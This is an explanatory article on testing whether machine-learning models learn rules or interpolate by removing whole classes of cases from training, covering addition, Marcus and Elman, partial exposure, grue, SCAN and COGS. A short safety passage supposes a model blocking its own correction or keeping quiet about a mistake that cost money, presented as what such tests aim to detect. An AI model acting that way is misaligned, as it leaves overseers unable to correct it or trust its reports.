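# Removing whole classes of situations from training to test whether a model learned a rule

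## Rules, interpolation and the logic of a held-out class

A machine-learning model can get a new case right in two ways. It may have learned a rule, a mapping that uses only the relevant features of a case and so gives the right answer whether or not similar cases were in training. Or it may interpolate, answering the new case by its similarity to training cases (psychologists call this exemplar-based generalization, and some computer scientists call it case-based). Testing on a held-out class is a way to distinguish the two. The experimenter removes a whole kind of situation from the training data, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the missing kind.

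Addition provides a simple example. There are 10,000 problems of the form a + b in which both numbers lie between 0 and 99. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed the 441 in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60, such as 50 + 50. They trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the other 9,559. Its accuracy fell sharply on the removed problems. When they set test problems aside at random instead, the model answered all of them correctly.

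The difference between those two runs comes from how the experimenters divided the data. A model learns from the examples in a training set and is measured on a separate test set. The usual random split leaves almost every test case with close neighbors in training. If experimenters remove 441 addition problems at random, 50 + 50 still has, on average, between seven and eight of its eight immediate neighbors in the training set. Those usually include 49 + 50 = 99 and 51 + 50 = 101, and a model can reach 100 from those answers without any procedure for adding. A structured split divides the data by a criterion, so that the test cases differ in kind from the training cases. If the criterion is "both numbers between 40 and 60", the nearest remaining problems to 50 + 50 are ones like 39 + 50 and 61 + 50, eleven steps away.

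A random split cannot show whether a model learned a rule or interpolated, because either would produce a high score. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that if training and test items overlap at all, a network may have memorized a local approximation of the function that happens to work on the test. The random split is still useful as a control arm, a comparison model trained identically except for one stated difference. In the addition experiment, it showed that a training set of that size was large enough, so a shortage of data cannot explain the model's failure on the held-out class.

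Failure on the held-out class is easier to interpret than success, because a model can succeed without learning the rule. A model that treated the numbers as quantities, and drew a straight line from 39 + 50 = 89 to 61 + 50 = 111, would get 50 + 50 = 100 at the midpoint without ever carrying a digit. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) starts from the general form of this problem, which is that data never fully determine how a learner should treat cases beyond them. How the learner treats those cases depends on its inductive biases, its preferences among patterns that fit the data equally well. The paper treats rules and exemplars as the ends of a continuum, according to how many features of a case the learner uses, and its partial-exposure design measures where a model falls on that continuum.

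Following a rule still requires memory. To add 42 and 57 column by column, a model must have memorized that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues count a model as following a rule if the set of such memorized parts is finite and a training set of reasonable size can cover it. A fair test therefore removes the class from training but keeps the parts. In the addition case, 45 and 52 both stay in training, in problems such as 45 + 12 and 8 + 52, but are never added to each other.

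### Where in training a class can go missing

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of general writing. Midtraining continues this on a smaller set of selected documents. Post-training then uses examples of desired behavior, or rewards for it, to turn the text predictor into something like an assistant. An experimenter can remove a class at any of these stages, and the choice affects what the result means. Removing it from pretraining requires training a new model from the beginning, which takes a lot of compute, but ensures that no earlier stage taught the missing material. Removing it only from post-training takes far less compute, but the model may have already learned the material in an earlier stage.

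The addition experiment is of the kind that is easier to run. Hu and colleagues took pretrained models and removed the square only from the data for further training, or fine-tuning. The web text used to pretrain GPT-2 very likely contained some sums from inside the square. Such examples are direct evidence about the held-out class, and any direct evidence that remains after the removal is a leak. Here a leak could only have helped the model, so it can't explain the failure. If the model had succeeded, the leak would have been an obvious alternative explanation.

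Problems like 45 + 12 are indirect evidence because they lie outside the held-out class but still carry information about how to treat it. A learner needs some indirect evidence to find a rule.

### Why it matters whether a disposition is a rule

Safety researchers want to know whether a model has learned general rules for dispositions, where a failure can matter more than a wrong sum. Dispositions are tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as admitting mistakes or accepting correction. A developer can train only on situations that somebody has thought of and that the developer can stage and grade. After release, the model will meet others, such as unfamiliar tools, longer tasks and requests nobody anticipated. Some of the situations that matter most are ones no developer wants to stage for real, such as a chance for the model to block its own correction.

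Suppose a company trains a model to admit its mistakes in thousands of conversations about homework, recipes and computer code, and a customer then puts it in charge of payments. If the model learned a rule that depends only on whether it made an error that someone needs to know about, it should also admit an error that has already cost money. If it interpolates, its behavior will depend on which training cases the new situation resembles, and those may be cases where it continued the task without comment. A random split would test the model on more conversations about homework, recipes and code, so it would not distinguish between these possibilities. Removing every case involving money from training and testing the model on those cases might distinguish between them.

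Learning a rule is also not always desirable. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a system which applies one decision rule everywhere may over-generalize where the data contain many rare exceptions. Some rules are also bad in themselves, such as "Accept correction from anyone who offers it." The experimenter has to say which rule the model should have learned before a held-out class can test for it.

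### The argument in cognitive science

The question is much older than language models. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised it against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind by networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. They defended the older view that thinking operates on structured symbols, and their best-known evidence was what they called systematicity: the ability to understand some sentences comes tied to the ability to understand certain others. Nobody who speaks English natively can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Somebody who had memorized a phrase book might be in exactly that position, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. (Vocabulary, they allowed, really is like this. A person can know "cat" and have no idea about "deciduous conifer".)

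If a mind builds two sentences from the same parts by the same operations, then a mind that can understand one can also understand the other. If each thought is a separate node in a network, nothing in the architecture rules out a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that makes such inferences only from premises it learned on a particular day. A connectionist could reply that real networks happen to lack such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that someone still has to identify the mechanism that prevents them.

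That argument concerns what an architecture guarantees. Enough training might still close the gaps an architecture permits, in which case learning would be the missing mechanism. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested this by training networks on a very simple rule, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The networks had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and had to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 such numbers mastered the task. A network trained only on the even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, failed on the odd ones because it put a 0 in the last place there too. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives a four-digit version in which the network generally turns 1111 into 1110, while the people he asked answered 1111. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning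 rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

The reason lies in backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's connections. For a connection that runs into an output unit, the change at each step is

Δw = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · a

where η is the learning rate, t the target for that output unit, o its actual output, and a the activation of the unit at the other end of the connection. The sending unit's activation multiplies the change in the earlier layer as well, so an input unit that is always 0 never has its connections adjusted. And the formula contains nothing about the other output units. Nine of them can learn to copy perfectly without this helping the tenth, whose target was 0 every single time. Marcus was careful to add that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since the probability of a final 1 in its training data was zero.

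Marcus generalized the result with the idea of a training space. If every input is described by a list of yes-or-no features, an input lies inside the training space when each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. It lies outside when some value never appeared. Odd numbers lie outside the space of a network trained on even ones. Marcus informally called generalization inside the space "interpolation", which is broader than answering by similarity because a network may also be using a rule there. Training on a feature in one task did not help his networks generalize to it in another. He trained one network to copy both even and odd numbers, and then to reverse the order of the digits using only even numbers. It could not reverse the odd ones.

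Jeff Elman, who had built one of the models Marcus criticized, a network that predicts the next word of a sentence, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He objected that "outside the training space" could mean two things. It could mean an input with a feature the network has never seen. He found failure on such inputs unremarkable, noting that cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. It could also mean a familiar item in an unfamiliar role. He thought this was the more important question, and he reported a result on it.

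He trained a network on 1,000 sentences of a small artificial language in which "boy" was sometimes the subject but never the object. Early in training, after the fragment "the girl talks to", the network predicted other human nouns much more strongly than "boy". By 10,000 training steps it also predicted "boy". The word had appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" elsewhere, as the subject of verbs like "eat" and "give", so the network had come to represent it similarly. After much more training the prediction faded again. Because "boy" was common elsewhere, its absence as an object was evidence that it did not belong there, and each time the network predicted "boy" and another word followed, the error weakened the prediction.

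Marcus answered that this missed his point. Many words can follow "talks to", so a network can succeed by sorting "boy" into a class it already has. Copying is different because each new input needs its own new output, which no familiar class supplies. People who have read "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" will complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but Elman's type of network, with one unit for each word, did not. Marcus had already reported a simulation much like Elman's, including the later fading, and described it as getting "the right prediction for the wrong reason". The two hardly disagreed about what the networks did. Elman's network was interpolating, but over a similarity it had learned, which let it generalize to cases that look far from its training data on the surface.

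Later work has made it fairly clear how far each of them was right. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, proved a version of Marcus's claim. Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner trained on data D gives to a word w, and let τ be some transformation of words. Suppose that transforming the data and the word together leaves the rating as it was, and that τ happens to leave the data unchanged. Then

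L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

Suppose the learner trains on two-letter words that use only the letters A to X, where doubles such as AA are good and mismatches such as AG are bad, and suppose τ swaps Y and Z in the second position. No training word contains either letter, so τ leaves the data unchanged, and the learner must rate YY and YZ alike. Ordinary networks meet the first condition, up to the randomness of their starting weights, when each letter has its own input unit. In the experiments, networks with this coding showed no sign of distinguishing YY from YZ. When each letter instead switched on three of 26 units, so that different letters could share units, the networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though imperfectly.

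Geiger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They agree with Marcus about codes in which each dimension stands for one property or one item. But when they used random vectors, or vectors pretrained on other tasks, their networks learned to tell same from different on items that had never appeared in training. A network trained on simple pairs could then judge pairs of pairs with no further examples. Language models represent words by learned vectors of this general sort, so Marcus's proof does not apply to them, though his standard of evidence still does. Geiger and colleagues followed that standard by keeping their test items entirely separate from the training items.

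Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a system can have a gap anywhere, however well it performs on either side, but wrong that networks must have such gaps. Elman's work is the most useful for designing this kind of test. His distinction explains why the held-out class should combine familiar parts, since otherwise a failure may show only that the parts were missing from training. His fading "boy" is a warning about partial removal, because the sentences with "talks to" stayed in the data, always with some other word in the slot. Similarly, an experimenter who deletes a model's admissions of costly mistakes but leaves in the conversations where those mistakes happen is giving the model examples of keeping quiet about them, not creating a gap.

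## Stating in advance what each hypothesis predicts

A held-out class can show whether a model learned a rule or is interpolating only if the two hypotheses predict different answers for that class, and in many tests they don't. The partial-exposure design of Dasgupta and colleagues is about the smallest test in which they do. It uses two features with two values each, and the experimenter shows the learner three of the four combinations and holds out the fourth.

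In their example, each object is a green or purple diamond or circle. An object's name depends only on its color: green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps" (both invented words). The learner sees green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles with their names, and then has to name a green circle.

| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | dax | held out (correct answer: dax) |
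| **Purple** | fep | fep |

A learner that has found the rule ignores the green circle's shape and answers "dax". An exemplar learner compares the green circle with the examples it has seen. The green circle shares its color with the green diamond, a dax, and its shape with the purple circle, a fep. It shares nothing with the purple diamond. With one match for each name, the exemplar learner should give each about half the time.

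The purple diamond is the key item in this design because it helps only the rule learner. Comparing it with the purple circle shows that an object can change shape and keep its name, which the rule learner needs in order to discard shape. The diamond shares neither color nor shape with the green circle, so the exemplar learner can't use it to name that object.

### Separating feature bias from exemplar bias

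A model could also answer wrongly because some features are easier to learn than others. If it learns shape more readily than color, it may favor "fep" regardless of how it generalizes. Dasgupta and colleagues call this feature-level bias and distinguish it from exemplar bias, the tendency to decide by many features when fewer would do. To measure the two biases, they train the same kind of model on two further sets of examples and test it on the same green circle.

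| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on feature bias | depends on feature bias |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | all three kinds | dax | undecided |

In cue conflict, color and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the model favors. In zero shot, the model never sees a circle. Both kinds of learner should then go by color, and the score shows whether the model learned color at all and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape. If A is the share of held-out cases that a model gets right, then

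feature bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar bias = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

A positive feature bias means the learner favors the relevant feature, and a negative one means it favors the irrelevant feature. An exemplar bias of zero indicates that the learner is using a rule. The purple circles added in partial exposure all fit a rule based on color, so they should not hurt a rule learner's performance.

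### What the tests found

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on points in a plane, using models whose behavior they knew. Linear classifiers, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an exemplar bias of zero. Gaussian processes, which predict from closeness to the training points, had a high exemplar bias, and small neural networks fell in between.

They then trained a small recurrent network to tell positive from negative film reviews. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews, equally often in positive and negative ones. In cue conflict, the network classified 19.7% of the held-out reviews correctly, so it was mostly relying on the word. In zero shot, where no training review contained "film", it got 84% right. In partial exposure it got 30.1%, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

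An undecided exemplar learner would have scored about 50%, so the 30.1% reflects both biases. With partial exposure, the network scored about a sixth of the way from its cue-conflict score to its zero-shot score, so it used sentiment only a little.

Larger networks showed a similar effect with photographs of celebrities. Blond men are rare in the collection, and the experimenters held them out of training. A ten-layer network trained to tell men from women classified 60% of the blond men correctly when its training data included blond women, and 75% when it didn't. Removing the blond women helped because the training data no longer linked blond hair to women.

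Partial exposure makes the irrelevant feature correlate with the label (the coefficient is 0.58). To test whether this correlation alone explained the result, Dasgupta and colleagues built another training set with the same correlation, but in which the fourth combination supplied a quarter of the examples with its label. Performance came close to the zero-shot level, so the result depended on the combination being completely absent. This also means that including a fairly modest share of examples from the combination in training can hide an exemplar bias.

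Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, applied partial exposure to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can use information from its weights (the connection strengths that training adjusts) or from its context (the input it is given when it answers). The researchers trained small transformers on artificial stimuli, each made of two lists of 32 numbers, one standing for color and one for shape. When a model had to store the three combinations in its weights, it followed the rule completely on the fourth.

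For the context version, they first trained a model to pick up new labels from examples in its context, and only then showed it the three combinations there. It now split evenly between the two candidate labels, as an exemplar learner would. (They included a third label, so that random guessing could not produce the same split.)

By contrast, a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, moved partway from its cue-conflict baseline toward the rule when given color and shape words in its context. A model with 7 billion parameters moved less, and one with 1 billion hardly moved. Training data also mattered, since a small transformer followed the rule from context after training on sequences that required this.

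These results from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't establish a general fact about neural networks. The review and photograph networks also stored what they learned in their weights, yet they interpolated where Chan's transformers followed a rule. The networks differed in architecture, and the artificial stimuli favored neither feature, whereas real reviews and photographs usually favor one.

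Later work on a larger model suggests nearly the opposite. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description. When asked to pick the name that fitted a description, the model scored close to zero. When it had the same sentences in its context instead, its score was nearly perfect. This result makes it unsafe to assume that a current model will generalize by rule from its weights and by exemplar from its context. It doesn't refute Chan and colleagues, because reversing a statement is a different task from ignoring an irrelevant feature.

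### Working out what interpolation predicts

Counting shared features is a crude model of interpolation. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out what a more capable version would do. They studied kernel models, which predict a new case from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cases. They assumed that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many parts they share. For an input with two parts, z₁ and z₂, the model's output on a training case then has the form

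f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

where f₁₂ is a value for that particular combination. For a held-out combination the last term drops out, because training never gave it a value. All the model can do is add up what it learned about the parts.

A similarity-based learner can pass a partial-exposure test if it credits the parts and not the whole combination. If "dax" is scored as +1 and "fep" as −1, changing a diamond from purple to green raises its score from −1 to +1. A learner that adds the same 2 points to the purple circle's score of −1 gets +1 for the green circle, which is the correct answer.

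If it credits the combination to some extent, it makes a characteristic error. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated this for a task in which the model adds two hidden values. Every held-out answer shrinks by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values that appear in training with every partner, and S measures how strongly the model's internal code represents single parts. Suppose the values run from −4 to 4 and training includes only pairs that contain a 0, so p = 1. If S = 0.4, then m = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. Image networks trained on pictures of digits showed the same kind of shrinkage. An experimenter who recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed it.

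A kernel model of this kind cannot do other tasks. For example, it cannot infer that A belongs with C from the facts that A belongs with B and B with C. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, a 2026 study of cellular automata, uses a stronger test, a held-out case on which similarity-based predictors provably give the wrong answer. Passing a test like that is much better evidence that a model learned a rule than passing one that can be solved by adding up the parts.

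Experimenters cannot derive the predictions as neatly for natural language, but they can still compute them. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model to word pairs from that text, then compared how all three models chose between *-ity* and *-ness* when forming nouns from invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive".

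For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, where English is regular, the rule-based and exemplar-based models made identical predictions, so those words could not show which model better described GPT-J. For *-ive* and *-ous*, where English varies, the best exemplar-based model matched GPT-J slightly more often than the best rule-based one, on 68.8% of words against 66.2% for *-ive* and 70.3% against 65.7% for *-ous*. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the prediction that, if a rule produces "selfishness", GPT-J's confidence in that word should not depend on how often it occurred in training. Its confidence did depend on frequency, for every type of adjective. This is evidence against a model that uses only rules, though a network could memorize common words and still apply a rule to new ones.

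### When several rules fit the same data

A wrong answer on the held-out class may come from a different rule rather than from interpolation. In the dax example, the three training combinations fit "green things are daxes" and "green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep" equally well. A learner using the second rule would call every green circle a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues exclude the second rule by definition, because they take a rule to use as few features as possible, but the training examples don't exclude it.

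Philosophers call this underdetermination. The best-known example is Nelson Goodman's from the 1950s, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. For some future time t, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

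In a held-out test, the experimenter chooses t. The training data correspond to the emeralds examined before t, and the held-out class corresponds to those examined after it. A model that learned a grue-like rule would be right about every case outside the held-out class and wrong about every case in it.

Whether the definition of "grue" needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to that person "green" would seem the artificial word. Appeals to simplicity also depend on the starting language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the situation to a programming language that has no built-in multiplication,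 only the function 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in many past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects his riddle to machine learning, also discusses the idea that green things look alike to people because noticing them was useful to their ancestors. A neural network has no such ancestry. Its inductive biases determine which of the rules that fit the data it learns, and that rule won't necessarily be the one a person would choose.

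In one example from grammar, neither rule is contrived. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can get the right question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because they are the same word, "does". The held-out class consisted of sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

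The 50 networks trained on each version of the data differed only in their random starting points, and all of them scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On the held-out class, the networks whose performance had settled scored either 100% or 0%. Those that scored 0% were applying the first-auxiliary rule without exception, although their score could be mistaken for a complete failure to generalize. Networks that had seen too few distinct sentence structures memorized them instead, handling those structures correctly but failing to extend the rule to others.

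An experimenter should therefore write down the answer each hypothesis predicts, and record the model's answers as well as its score. Scores should also be recorded for each training run, because an average of 50% could mean that the model followed neither rule consistently in any run, or that it learned one rule in half the runs and the other rule in the rest. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 runs per setting on the same question task to study such splits.

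### Checking whether the remaining data determine the answer

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Before removing a class, an experimenter should likewise ask whether the remaining examples determine the right answers for that class.

The remaining training data never strictly determine one rule, since some grue-like rule will always fit them while differing from the intended rule on the held-out class. It is more useful to ask whether the data decide among a list of candidates. The experimenter writes down the intended rule and any other rule that a sensible person might draw from the remaining data, then works out what each predicts for the held-out class. If two candidates fit the data but disagree on that class, an answer that contradicts the intended rule is not necessarily a mistake, because the model may have learned the other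 candidate.

Marcus's even numbers fail this check, because "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" both fit the training data. Training on harmless mistakes alone also fails, because "admit mistakes" and "admit mistakes that cost nothing" both fit. The addition experiment does much better, because the only alternatives to ordinary addition are rules like "add, except when both numbers lie between 40 and 60", which nobody would infer from data that contain no sign of those borders.

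An experimenter can repair a failed design by adding indirect evidence, but evidence that favors one rule is different from evidence that excludes the other. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) added 10,000 questions that fit only the first-auxiliary rule to 100,000 ambiguous ones. This excluded the main-auxiliary rule, since only the first-auxiliary rule fit all the data, and the network's score for the main-auxiliary rule went to 0%.

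Qin and colleagues, by contrast, left every question ambiguous and varied some of the accompanying statements, which the networks only had to repeat. When all of those statements had a clause between subject and verb, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing", the networks strongly favored the main-auxiliary rule. When no statement had such a clause, none of the 50 networks learned the rule. Repeating a statement is compatible with either way of forming questions, so the statements changed the networks' preference without making the other rule wrong. A held-out test in this situation measures inductive bias, not whether the model understood its training data.

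Removing a class can also make a wrong rule more accurate on the remaining data. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each case has a context and two features, and the answer is either category 1 or category 2. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. In the full data, the context alone predicts the answer only half the time. They then removed every case in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. This left category 1 as the answer in two thirds of context 1 cases and category 2 as the answer in two thirds of context 2 cases. A model could now do fairly well on the remaining cases by using the context and memorizing the exceptions, but on the removed cases the context always predicts the wrong answer. Image networks trained on this version scored below chance, whereas with smaller removals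 they scored above it. An experimenter can find such a shortcut before training by checking how well each part of the input alone predicts the answer once the class is removed.

A model may fail to find the answer even when it is identifiable. Lampinen and colleagues built a body of facts about 110 categories, replaced the real words with nonsense so that pretraining could not help, and included every fact the test questions required in the training documents. For some categories they gave only the parent category. For example, a model might learn that a gruds is an abmes and have to infer everything else about it from what abmes are like. Gemini did poorly on these categories whether it learned the facts by fine-tuning or from context. This failure does count against the model, because the answers followed from the facts it was given.

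### The objection that generalization comes in degrees

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object to the whole contrast, at least for language. They define a rule as a generalization with open variables that any member of a general type can fill, regardless of frequency, similarity or context. They argue that language doesn't work like that. For example, green tea is more yellow than green. Someone who knows the verb "dax" can work out "dax twice", but "think twice" means to hesitate. "50 is the new 40" makes sense, but "103 is the new 101" would need an unusual setting. People's judgments of sentences also come in degrees. On this view, speakers know a vast network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function that range from single words to abstract patterns. A language model that fails a strict test of rules may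 therefore be using language as people do.

They accept that mathematics, logic and programming rely on rules, and that a fully abstract rule could exist in language as the limiting case of a construction. They also accept that language models can now generalize by rule when a task requires it, and cite the reversals Gemini performed in context.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every departure from a template as a failure. It is a weaker objection to held-out tests themselves, because they can measure how rule-like a model's behavior is. Exemplar bias is measured on a continuum, and Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J's rule-like behavior was one end of a gradient. A rule can also take context into account. If a rule is a mapping that uses only the relevant features, it should include context wherever context is relevant. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models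 learn categories in pretraining, accordingly separates the ability to apply a category to unseen members when the context is irrelevant from the ability to adjust to the context when it matters.

The experimenter still has to meet one part of the objection by justifying the claim that a feature is irrelevant before counting sensitivity to it as a fault. That is easy for the word "film" in a review, because the word doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. It would be much harder for the word after "green", because a model that gave "green tea" and "green cube" the same shade would be following the simpler rule but getting the tea's color wrong.

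## Choosing which combinations to hold out: compositional benchmarks

The partial-exposure test has only four combinations. Most tasks have thousands, and a model's score can depend heavily on which ones the experimenter removes. The most relevant research is on compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Its benchmarks are public datasets with fixed training and test sets. They hold out three main kinds of class: familiar words in new contexts, new sentence structures built from familiar ones, and outputs longer than any in training.

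### A word in new contexts

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of 20,910 navigation commands built from 13 words. There are six possible actions, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of them.

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
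| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The recurrent networks read a command word by word and then wrote the actions one at a time. When a random 80% of the commands were used for training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Even when training included only 4% of the commands, accuracy was about 93%. But these tests contained little that was new. In a training set with 2% of the commands, every phrase that a test command joined with "and" or "after" had already appeared, eight times on average, so the network only had to join phrases it had already seen.

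For the "jump" split, Lake and Baroni kept the bare command "jump" in training and removed every longer command that contains it. They also kept every command without "jump", so the training set still showed how "twice", "around" and "and" work. On commands like "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. When they did the same with "turn left", the best network scored 90.3%.

The two removals left very different indirect evidence. The action LTURN still appeared throughout the remaining outputs, because "walk left" means LTURN WALK, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". The network's internal codes for the commands reflected this. On a scale where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk". The command closest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. Unlike "boy" and "girl" in Elman's experiment, "jump" and "walk" shared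 almost no contexts.

The "jump" split may not be a fair test, because the training data fit both "jump is a verb like walk" and "jump is a command that only occurs alone". Lake and Baroni accepted that the setup was arguably too opaque for a computational model. They retrained the best network with some of the longer "jump" commands added back to the training data, and tested it on the others. It scored 38.3% with 8 of these commands added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a rule for verbs would need only enough examples to recognize "jump" as a verb, whereas the network improved gradually, which is more like interpolation.

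*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoids the fairness problem by holding out a combination whose words all occur in many other combinations. The training set includes "walk right" and "jump around left", for example, but never "jump around right". Recurrent networks failed this test too. A review of the early work, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), concludes that the networks generalize in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way".

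Even the network's 90% score on "turn left" did not mean that it had found the rule a person would use. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined something to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", though hardly anyone who understood the longer command would fail on the shorter one.

### Greater length

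For SCAN's length split, Lake and Baroni trained on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. The best network on this split scored 20.8%. They examined the errors of the network that did best across all the experiments, which scored 13.8% here. It succeeded almost only on the shortest of the new outputs, and only when the command had eight or nine words. In training, outputs of 20 or more actions had always come from commands of that length. "Jump around left thrice" also needs 24 actions, but it has only four words, so it looks like a training command with a short output.

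A model can also fail a length test because it stops writing too early. To check this, Lake and Baroni made two networks continue until their outputs had the correct length. The best network's score rose to 60.2%, but the other's rose only to 23.6%, so stopping early explained much of the first network's failure but little of the second's. Anyone who holds out larger cases needs a similar check.

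### New roles and new structures

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) moved closer to ordinary English. The model translates a sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent is x₁. The training set has 24,155 examples and 21 deliberate gaps, and the test has 1,000 sentences for each gap.

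Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the two never appeared together in training. The other three are structural, with sentence structures that are themselves new.

| Kind of gap | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Lexical | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
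| Structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Structural | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

Kim and Linzen trained small transformers and two kinds of recurrent network. All scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds. On the gaps, the transformers averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Every model scored at or near zero on the structural gaps, but the transformers got nearly all passives like "A muffin was blessed" right. On most lexical gaps, scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples.

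The "hedgehog" gap resembles Elman's experiment with "boy", but COGS has only one training sentence with "hedgehog", which is too few for the word's absence as an object to suggest that it can't be one. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of such sentences from one to 100, scores on the lexical gaps improved significantly. With 100 sentences, the benefit of seeing the word more often apparently outweighed the harm of never seeing it as an object.

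The structural gaps are more controversial. In training, modified noun phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, so the data fit both a rule that any noun phrase can have a modifier and a rule that only objects can. Geiger and others argued in 2019 that a training set is fair only if it shows a baseline learner how each function applies to each of its possible arguments. The COGS training set doesn't meet that standard for any of the structural gaps. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) rejects this objection, arguing that the benchmark concerns human-like generalization and that people can process a familiar structure in a new role. Kim and Linzen likewise point out that children probably don't hear modifiers in every position, yet learn a general rule for them.

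This is a good reason to want models to pass, but it shows only that learners with human biases choose the general rule, not that the training data favor it. A failure on "The cake on the table burned" may therefore reflect a different inductive bias rather than interpolation. The lexical gaps are better evidence of whether a model interpolates, because the training set contains many other nouns that appear as both subjects and objects.

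### Maximum compound divergence

SCAN and COGS depend on a person to think of which combinations to hold out. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced that step with a calculation. In their terms, atoms are the elementary parts of an example, and compounds are the ways it combines those parts. Their principle of maximum compound divergence is to keep the distribution of atoms in the training and test sets as similar as possible while making the distribution of compounds as different as possible.

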